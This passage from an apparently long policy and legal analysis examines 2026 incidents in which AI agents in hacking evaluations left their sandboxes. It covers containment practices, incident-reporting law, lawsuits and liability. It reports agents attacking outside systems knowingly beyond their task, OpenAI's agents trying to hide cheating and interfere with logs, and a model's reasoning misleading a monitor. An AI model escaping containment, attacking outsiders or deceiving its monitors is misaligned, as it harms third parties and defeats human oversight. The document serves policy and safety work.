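Verified isolation would have helped most. At Irregular, it would have worked only if someone had checked every machine and credential in the exercise, because the models got online by several routes. At OpenAI, a simple check would have found no problem, because the agents' own machines had no direct internet connection. The practice's rule that a sandbox may connect only to the model's API would have helped there, because it would have excluded the package store.

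UK AISI had opened its connection deliberately, so a check would only have confirmed that the network was open as intended, and probing for mistakes would not have caught the problem either. On July 7, less than three weeks before the incident began, UK AISI had published a case study about using AI models to search its own research platform for misconfigurations. Under Anthropic's practices, the institute would have had to request an exception, which it probably would not have got because it had no live monitor that could stop a run.

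Checking that a task is solvable before a run does not ensure that it stays solvable. The research model's target shut down after 24 hours, and the early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally cut itself off from its target. Both tasks could have passed the check and then become impossible. A host should therefore keep checking the target while the agent works, and pause the run if the target disappears. The initial check might have helped most at OpenAI, where tasks that no model had ever solved dominated the agents' message board.

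A clear scope would probably have stopped Opus 4.7, and a list of permitted targets might have kept the research model from attacking machines it thought belonged to other contestants. Mythos 5 is harder to predict, because it usually did severe harm in Anthropic's simulations even when the tasks stated a scope. OpenAI's agents already knew they were acting outside their task.

Live monitoring works best when the harm comes long after the first violation, as it did with Mythos 5 at Irregular. There was much less time to react with Opus 4.7. The monitor that Anthropic built for its own tests blocks a suspicious command before it runs, but under the practices, partners need only end the exercise once the model has violated the scope. A single command can delete an account or publish a package, so partners also need a monitor that blocks commands before they run.

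The practices don't seem to require a working way for the agent to quit. Adding one would take little effort, and agents would probably use it, judging by the early Opus 4.6's failed attempts to quit and the replays of the research model.

### What the practices leave open

The practices cover hacking tests but leave out some other risky work. In Anthropic's simulations, Mythos 5 often tried to escape its sandbox during ordinary software work too. In August, Anthropic was still developing companion practices for partners that use Mythos 5 outside evaluations, where it also runs without cyber safeguards.

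The larger omission is the developer's duties to the host. Anthropic's rules place nearly all the duties on the partner, but in the Irregular tests Anthropic misdescribed the network in the prompt and misconfigured the quit command. A host could follow every practice and still receive a faulty prompt. Anthropic also doesn't promise to tell partners when one of its models misbehaves elsewhere, a warning that UK AISI needed before its July test.

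No published deadlines exist for developers and evaluation hosts to notify each other or to warn affected parties. Anthropic took days to tell Irregular, and UK AISI took days to tell OpenAI. Both could easily have met a deadline of a few hours for a bare warning that a network was open or that a model had attacked outsiders.

Anthropic has also not announced who will check that partners comply. It asked them to "commit", which leaves it in a similar position to before July, when it relied on a closed network it had not properly checked. It could ask for the record of failed connection attempts before each test. It could also inspect the host's systems itself, but then the company under evaluation would be auditing its evaluator, and could use a minor breach as a reason to withdraw access. An outside security firm could inspect the systems instead and give both sides the result.

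It is also unclear who pays for these practices. A partner needs staff to supervise the probing, computing power for a second sandbox, and a monitor that can process thousands of long runs. A commercial host like Irregular can add these costs to its price, but a non-profit that refuses payment from developers to protect its independence can't. Anthropic could give such evaluators its own monitor, but then the developer's software would monitor the evaluator's entire test.

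Time may be a bigger obstacle than money. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete its tests before a release, which leaves little time to probe a sandbox at length. According to its October account, UK AISI needed several teams, help from the National Cyber Security Centre and about two months to restart most of its evaluations. A group of ten people might have to stop running hacking tests.

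Free tools reduce the burden somewhat. UK AISI released parts of its research software in June 2026 as an "Engineering Playbook", and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that AI safety non-profits around the world have adopted the institute's evaluation tools. But an evaluator still has to employ someone who can configure the tools correctly and respond to alarms.

### Can a critical evaluator stay independent?

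The exception for internet access gives Anthropic influence over what evaluators can test. An evaluator that suspects a model is dangerous only when online must persuade Anthropic that the test is safe. Anthropic might refuse for good reasons, as it probably should have done with UK AISI's July test. It might also refuse because the result would be embarrassing, and outsiders couldn't tell which reason applied. Publishing each refusal with a short reason would help, as would letting a government institute settle disputes.

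Evaluators already depend on developers, and sometimes governments, for access to models. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reports that the Trump administration asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI before release, then withdrew the request. The request may be why Anthropic left Mythos 5.1 out of the institute's pre-release testing in September. An evaluator that meets every security rule can therefore still lose access for unrelated reasons.

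Evaluators could instead work inside the developer. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators need the same access as employees, because testing a finished model just before release could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model.

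Embedded evaluation would solve part of the cost problem, because a developer that provides the sandbox also has to secure it. A small evaluator could then run dangerous tests without building its own network. But it would work on the developer's machines, with access that the developer could withdraw, and only the developer might be able to see faults in the test environment. Apollo has an interest in the idea, because it has taken steps towards becoming an embedded evaluator. Embedded evaluators seem most useful for studying a developer's internal controls, and some tests would still need environments that the developer doesn't run.

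### OpenAI's list and its promised meetings

On August 4, almost four weeks before Anthropic published its practices, OpenAI listed the matters it would review in its own work with outside testers, but it did not propose any rules.

| Subject | OpenAI's list, August 4 | Anthropic's practices, August 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Which tests need extra care | To be identified | All hacking tests with reduced safeguards |
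| Internet access | Assess each request | Off by default, with exceptions |
| Lowered safeguards | Assess each request | Taken as given |
| Isolation and monitoring | Set expectations | Specific requirements |
| Credentials | Set expectations | API keys stay outside the sandbox |
| Stopping a run | Agree on conditions | End any run that violates its scope |
| Probing and solvable tasks | Not listed | Required before testing |
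| Notification and escalation | Clearer processes | Not covered |

OpenAI's list covers two important questions that Anthropic's practices leave out. One is notification, which should be among the first duties in any agreement and which Irregular and UK AISI had both just had to improvise. OpenAI also planned to ask whether a test needs lowered safeguards at all. Anthropic's practices are based on the assumption that it does, but a test that could get a useful answer with the filters on would be safer for everyone.

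Anthropic's practices are much more useful to an engineer, who could start applying them the same day. "Setting expectations" for isolation could mean anything from a sealed network to a sentence in an email.

OpenAI also promised to bring together national AI institutes, independent evaluators, other developers and other groups "in the coming weeks". The plan was sensible because the same hosts work for several developers and can't easily follow contradictory rules. It is unclear whether these groups met or what they decided.

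### Irregular's white paper

By August 4, Irregular had begun work on a white paper about how to contain hacking tests, and OpenAI said that day that it looked forward to taking part. Ten days later, Irregular promised that the paper would discuss standards for internet access, set out best practices for evaluation set-ups and propose research for when existing safeguards are no longer enough. Irregular does not appear to have published it by early December.

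The delay matters because Irregular has experience that no developer has. It has run similar tests for at least four of them, so it could describe which precautions they all accept and where they disagree. It has also argued that controlled internet access is sometimes critical to a realistic test, which conflicts with Anthropic's default. A paper explaining when a host needs that access, and how it would contain the agent, would advance the argument.

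### Is there a common standard yet?

By early December 2026, no industry or government body appeared to have issued a common standard for dividing these duties between developers and hosts, although several had published guidance on parts of the problem.

The main industry document, the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), predates the incidents. It outlines how member companies approach rigorous and secure outside assessments. As of September 2026, the Forum's newest listed technical report was from February and dealt with cyber risks in companies' safety frameworks. In May, Hurel and colleagues, with support from Google, proposed a shared framework that would give developers and evaluators common terms and access levels, but it focuses on protecting the model.

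On July 23, UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced that the network of government AI institutes had completed its first guidance on evaluation practice. Anthropic began searching its transcripts the same day, so the guidance could not draw on the results. The guidance leaves isolation settings for agent tests out of scope.

The United States came closest to filling the gap in October, when NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls the document the most detailed federal guidance on securing the sandboxes used in model tests. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale,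 2026) reports that the guidance is meant especially for tests of pre-release models and models with reduced safeguards.

Its ten voluntary practices cover much of what Anthropic's rules omit. They include preserving evidence, strengthening containment before a restart, coordinating with affected parties and notifying the government. Another is to validate and secure the monitors, which is a good idea given that Mythos 5's reasoning misled one of Anthropic's monitors.

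The guidance addresses organisations that train or evaluate agents, including both developers and hosts, but doesn't divide its ten practices between them. It also doesn't distinguish between them in its definition of an incident, which depends on the instructions and controls of an agent's "operator". In the Irregular tests, Anthropic gave the instructions and Irregular controlled the network, so each could reasonably have regarded the other as the operator for part of the test.

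Australia's guidance is for the senior leaders who authorise hacking tests. It recommends working out beforehand how an agent could misuse its tools and network access, giving it short-lived credentials that staff can revoke quickly, and testing the emergency shutdown. The shutdown test is a useful addition to Anthropic's list, because detecting a violation does little good if the command to stop the run fails.

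On September 22, Britain's prime minister committed the government to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable AI systems securely. UK AISI followed on October 12 with a plan to develop best practice with industry that could later inform formal technical standards. Britain has not set a date for the standards.

In the meantime, a host with several customers may receive different rules from each. The easiest solution is to apply the strictest rules to everyone, much as Irregular did when it cut off internet access for every model it tested. Anthropic's practices could spread to other developers' tests this way without any standards body adopting them. But a host can only extend rules about things it controls, such as the network and the monitor, and can't make another customer warn it about a dangerous model.

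## What the law requires when a test harms outsiders

Anthropic's practices and the government guidance are voluntary. California and the European Union already have laws that require developers to report serious AI incidents, and New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027. None of these laws requires a company that only hosts tests to report incidents, and none requires anyone to warn the affected party. Older laws on data protection, hacking and negligence fill some of these gaps, but they were written with human intruders in mind.

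### What counts as an incident

California's law is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. It applies to *frontier developers*, which train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a *critical safety incident* within 15 days of discovering it. There are four kinds:

- Unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, if this leads to death or injury. Changing or stealing the weights also counts.
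- Harm from a *catastrophic risk*, which means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury.
- Deception by a model to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

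New York's RAISE Act, as rewritten by the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, defines an incident almost as SB 53 does but allows only 72 hours to report it. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or knows enough to reasonably believe so. The law covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. SB 53 has no such limit, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows.

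The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents without undue delay. These include serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The EU's voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other harm.

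| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Providers of models with systemic risk |
| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code |
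| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Reporting duty on a host | None | None | None |

The two American states can fine only developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

Both state laws can require a developer to report an incident that happens during a test. Neither treats lending a model to an outside evaluator as "deployment", so the developer doesn't have to publish a transparency report first, but the duty to report incidents applies to any frontier model, deployed or not. An incident may still not qualify if the harm isn't severe enough. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, amendments to SB 53 narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that actually result in harm, which leaves out most near misses.

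### One break-in and the duties it creates

Suppose a developer's unreleased model, running on a vendor's machines, gets into the customer database of a European online shop. It copies the names, email addresses and passwords of 500 people and deletes one account. Nobody is hurt, and the shop spends $100,000 on repairs.

California would not require the developer to report the break-in. SB 53 lists cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight under catastrophic risk, but the damage would have to be 10,000 times larger to qualify. New York has a shorter reporting deadline, but the break-in doesn't meet the definition there either. The known incidents at Irregular also seem to fall far below both states' thresholds.

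In the EU, the break-in might count as a serious cybersecurity breach, or as a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, which in EU law include data protection. However, the AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase seems to refer to planned trials rather than accidents. Companies that signed the code of practice committed to reporting serious incidents across a model's whole lifecycle, so they would find it harder to rely on the exemption. Meta declined to sign the code when it appeared in 2025.

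Now suppose the database belonged to a hospital, and a patient died because the intrusion disrupted treatment. In both states, the developer would probably have to report loss of control of its model. The host would still have no duty to report, even if it had left the network open and knew first. The developer's deadline doesn't start until the developer learns of the incident, so a host that took a week to tell the developer would delay the report by a week without breaking either law.

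The deception category has a similar gap. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls. A model that fooled a vendor's monitor might not qualify, although the danger to outsiders would be the same. A developer could argue that the vendor's monitor was not one of its own controls, and a regulator could reply that the vendor was monitoring on the developer's behalf.

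OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face may come closest to being a reportable incident, because OpenAI ran the test and its agents tried to conceal their cheating. Chris Painter, METR's president, told the US Senate that the agents had tried to interfere with logs (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). OpenAI would have to report this behaviour if it demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk, which is a matter of judgement. Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI reported it, because California's public records law exempts incident reports. The state will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027.

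Hosts and affected parties can report incidents voluntarily, since both states accept reports from the public. California also protects certain employees of frontier developers who report serious dangers, but this protection does not appear to cover a host's staff.

The state laws could affect hosts indirectly. Large developers must publish a safety framework that describes how they use outside assessors and respond to critical incidents, and the state can fine them for not following it. If Anthropic put its practices for outside testers into its framework, California could enforce them. But this also gives developers a reason to leave specific promises out of their frameworks.

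### What data protection law adds

European data protection law distinguishes a *controller*, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a *processor*, which handles the data on a controller's behalf. A controller must report a breach to its regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, the controller must also tell the people affected. A processor must tell its controller about a breach without undue delay. The UK has nearly the same rules.

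In the example, the shop is the controller and has the main duty, but its 72-hour deadline starts only when it learns of the break-in. A payroll company hired by the shop would be its processor and would have to warn it about a breach. The developer and the host are not its processors, so this law doesn't require them to tell the shop about the break-in, even though their test caused it.

The developer and the host may have duties of their own once the customers' records are in their transcripts. If European law applies to them, whoever decides what to do with the copied records is probably a controller of that copy. This would usually be the developer, and the host would be its processor. A host that kept the transcripts for its own investigation might be a controller too. Either company would then need a lawful reason to keep the records and have duties if somebody stole them again.

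| | AI incident laws | European data protection law |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Nothing to report in California or New York; perhaps a report in the EU | Possible duties for its copy of the records |
| Host | None | Possible duties for its copy, usually as a processor |
| Online shop | None, but may report voluntarily | Must tell its regulator, and probably its customers, once it knows |

American breach laws also rely mainly on the breached organisation to give notice. California gives a business 30 days to notify residents whose unencrypted personal information an intruder has acquired. An email address with its password counts, but an email address alone doesn't, so many of the database rows an agent reads may not trigger a notice.

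Lowenstein Sandler points out that the party that caused an incident may hold the main evidence and never look at it. This affects whether a victim recognises a breach and when it has to report one. The firm suggests that companies check whether their contracts require notice of incidents that begin in a vendor's environment, even if they have no relationship with that vendor. An online shop could ask its own AI supplier to agree to give such notice, but it can't negotiate with every developer whose model might attack it.

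### Hacking laws and the missing intruder

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to someone who *intentionally* accesses a computer without authorisation and obtains information. Victims can also sue under it, usually if they have lost at least $5,000. They cannot use it to sue over the negligent design of software, so an affected company would probably have no claim under the act if it could prove only that a developer had trained a reckless model.

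Under the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, gaining access to a computer is an offence only if the person intends to gain access and knows that it is unauthorised. The person doesn't need to have a particular computer in mind, so someone who launches a hacking agent may well have the required intent. But a tester who believes that the agent can reach only simulated machines doesn't know that any access is unauthorised. A more serious offence covers people who are reckless about damaging a computer, but it also requires them to know that the act is unauthorised.

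On this reading, Anthropic and Irregular have a good defence for the period before anyone knew the network was open. UK AISI opened its connection deliberately, but its prompt authorised attacks only on the simulated networks, so its staff could also say they had not knowingly caused any unauthorised access. OpenAI is in a weaker position because its staff saw warnings in May and June, although seeing them didn't amount to knowing that agents would enter Hugging Face.

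Once a host receives a credible alert that an agent is inside a stranger's system, it can no longer easily claim that it didn't know about the unauthorised access if it lets the agent continue. This gives hosts a strong legal reason to stop a run immediately, but it may also reward organisations that don't monitor their tests closely. American courts can treat *wilful blindness* as knowledge, but only when someone believes that a fact is probably true and deliberately avoids confirming it. That would not cover a host that simply never checked its network.

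### The first lawsuit

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on September 29. According to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026), LASST alleges that the agents "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face without permission, and that employees or officers caused this "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness".

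The claim about the agents has good factual support, because their written reasoning showed that they knew the attack was outside their task. It is unclear, though, whether a court would treat an agent's knowledge as OpenAI's. Companies are commonly held responsible for what their employees know and do at work, but an agent is neither an employee nor a legal person. The claim about staff fits existing law better but is harder to prove.

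LASST also relies on section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, which took effect in January 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that under this section, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI cannot defend itself by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". LASST still has to show that OpenAI broke the state's computer crime law, which applies only to knowing access.

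The California section also matters for hosts, because a host that runs a model in its own harness has arguably "used" it. Defendants can still dispute foreseeability and argue that others were at fault. In a California court, Anthropic could therefore not defend itself by blaming Claude, but it could still blame Irregular. The RAISE Act similarly lets a developer argue that someone else was responsible for the harm from a critical safety incident.

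LASST may lose before a court considers any of this. It owns none of the computers involved, so it sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which requires plaintiffs to have lost money or property. LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public about the attack. In 2023, California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a medical association, provided the work served the group's existing mission and was separate from the lawsuit. LASST must show that its briefings meet both conditions. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

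The suit asks for an injunction and lawyers' fees, but not damages. The injunction would forbid OpenAI from knowingly causing unauthorised access through agents it develops or uses. This wording would also cover OpenAI's models in Irregular's environment, although the word "knowingly" would leave the same question unresolved.

Hugging Face has a more straightforward claim because its own servers were attacked, but it has not sued. Bot Mutiny reports that Tyler Whitmer, LASST's founder, told WIRED there were "structural reasons" for this. Victims may depend on AI developers as customers or partners, or prefer private compensation. If the most obvious plaintiffs don't sue, judges may take a long time to settle who is responsible.

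### Regulators

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, about seven weeks after serving it with a subpoena. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

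If those figures are right, they show how little the reporting laws require. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the other 50 or so incidents, even confidentially, unless they caused death, injury or enormous damage, or involved a dangerous deception. Nothing in the public reports suggests that any of them killed or injured anyone.

Xinhua describes two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance (interference with rights that a community shares). Bonta has an advantage over LASST because a state attorney general can sue without having lost money. He argues that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices, so the case doesn't depend entirely on whether anyone intended to hack Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit appears to single it out for a challenge that every major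 AI lab has identified. That is a fair complaint about enforcement, but other developers' incidents don't make OpenAI's statements about its own safety any more accurate.

California is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each of the two OpenAI entities it has sued. If a court counted one violation per incident, 80 incidents would cost them $400,000 in total, a small sum for OpenAI. Courts can count violations differently, for instance by the number of people misled. The state's other requests could cost much more, since it wants OpenAI to surrender profits from the alleged violations and change its practices.

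On September 28, Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight, as part of a lawsuit filed in June. The Federal Trade Commission has confirmed that it is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over potential harm to consumers. No court appears to have decided who is liable for any of the 2026 incidents, and no settlement over them appears to be public.

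None of the reported lawsuits targets an environment host. This may be because the greatest harm came when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI had no outside host at the time. In a suit over the Irregular incidents, a court would have to divide the blame between two companies that have each described the other's part in them.

### Who would pay?

The affected companies could sue for negligence, which doesn't require intent. They would have to prove that the developer or host owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and so caused their loss. Before July 2026, a defendant could plausibly have argued that it couldn't have foreseen an attack, but a host that now leaves a hacking test online by mistake would struggle to make that argument.

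The law is less clear about which precautions are reasonable. Robinson (2026), who writes about evidence in legal disputes, considers isolation, separate credentials and continuous monitoring recognised ways to manage risk, but not yet a settled legal standard of care for AI evaluations. Anthropic's practices could help create one, because courts often consider industry practice. A tester that committed to Anthropic's practices and then ignored them would be in a particularly weak position.

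A company harmed by a test might prove negligence and still recover little. Its main costs would probably be staff time, outside investigators and new credentials. These are purely financial losses, and courts in California and England often refuse negligence claims for such losses when the parties had no prior relationship. Deleted data might count as damaged property, but the law on this is not settled.

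Suppose a California court awarded an affected company $1 million and found the host 60% at fault and the developer 40%. The company could generally collect all of its economic losses from either one. If the developer paid it all, it could then seek $600,000 from the host. An indemnity in their contract could change this division, for example by making the developer pay everything because it had asked for a model without filters.

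Robinson notes that it is unknown whether the companies in these incidents had such a clause. A developer might prefer an indemnity from the host, but it would be worth little if a small host couldn't pay. Making hosts fully responsible could also lead non-profit evaluators to stop running hacking tests. It seems fairer for each side to cover losses from what it controlled. Irregular would then pay for losses from an open network and Anthropic for losses from a false prompt, and insurance would back the smaller party. Losses from the Irregular incidents would still be hard to divide, because both faults contributed.

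Any such dispute would depend on the logs. Under a US federal rule that Robinson describes, a court can order remedies if a party loses electronic records that it should have kept for a lawsuit and nobody can replace them. The court can impose the heaviest sanctions only if the party intended to deprive the other side of the evidence. A host should therefore suspend routine deletion when it discovers an incident, especially if the developer has kept no copy of the transcripts.

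### The Senate hearing

On September 30, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on AI agent attacks. Its chairman, Josh Hawley, said OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman had declined an invitation to testify. Hawley wants developers to be liable when their systems cause damage, on the principle that "if you break it, you pay for it". Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that his call for new AI regulation puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House.

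Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told senators that existing laws on negligence, product liability and deceptive practices might already apply. But he expects "a lot of confusing case law" without clearer legislation, because criminal laws traditionally require proof of human intent. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that Anthropic has also warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question.

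Ohm asked lawmakers to consider strict liability when agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. Under strict liability, a defendant must pay for harm without proof of fault. As Liu describes it, this proposal does not seem to cover any of the incidents at Irregular, UK AISI or Hugging Face. It would cover the worst future cases but leave break-ins at ordinary companies to negligence law, where damages are hardest to recover.

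Hawley's principle would cover those companies, but it leaves unclear who "broke" something when a developer's model attacks through a host's open network. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, reports that Hawley favours product-liability standards for developers. Those standards usually apply to products on the market, so a bill would have to extend them to unreleased models. If developers were liable to outsiders but could recover money from a careless host, victims wouldn't have to work out which company was at fault, and developers would have a reason to inspect the host's network before a test.

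Several senators worried that strict rules would help China. Joni Ernst argued that China would not pause if the United States did, while Ruben Gallego doubted that a government that tightly controls the internet would let rogue agents operate freely. The China argument applies more to proposals to slow development than to liability for break-ins or a duty to warn victims, because telling a company that an agent has entered its database doesn't delay the next model.

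### Outside audits

The White House has taken a voluntary approach. Under an accord signed on September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors.

An auditor could ask a developer for evidence that each host's network was closed before a test. But Irregular is not among the six companies, and it is unclear whether the audits will include outside test environments. An audit covering only the developer's own systems would have missed Irregular's open network. Even a good audit would only make incidents less likely, and someone would still have to warn the victims when one occurred.

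### Proposals for faster reporting

Andy Kim, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, was concerned that companies may never publicly report many agent incidents. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents acted against users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder, and wants companies to track such incidents systematically. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposes standard protocols for reporting incidents with internally deployed models. The protocols would specify what a report contains, who receives it and by when. IAPS also wants government agencies to get better at receiving and checking the reports.

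The proposal would help most if it covered hosts and used a lower threshold than SB 53's. A sensible trigger would be any unauthorised access to an outsider's system, even if it did no damage. Whichever organisation discovered the access first, developer or host, would have to warn the other and the affected party within a day, and send the government a fuller report within 72 hours.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act already let developers amend their reports, so a developer can report early and later correct mistakes like those in Anthropic's first account of its incidents. An affected company can also use an early report to change its passwords, even without knowing why the model attacked.

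Another objection is that agencies would receive more reports than they could read. Lotz mentions reports of tens of thousands of possible examples of problematic agent behaviour, and a rule that covered them all would make the serious ones hard to find. The number would be much smaller if the duty covered only access to outsiders' systems. Even if all of the 80 or so incidents in California's complaint qualified, an agency could handle them.

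The most serious objection is that reports can become evidence against the companies that file them. A host that expects a lawsuit may investigate less thoroughly or ask its lawyers to control what it writes down. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by keeping reports to the government confidential and barring plaintiffs from citing the filing of a report as proof of fault. These protections shouldn't cover the underlying logs, because an affected company may have no other way to prove what happened on its own systems.
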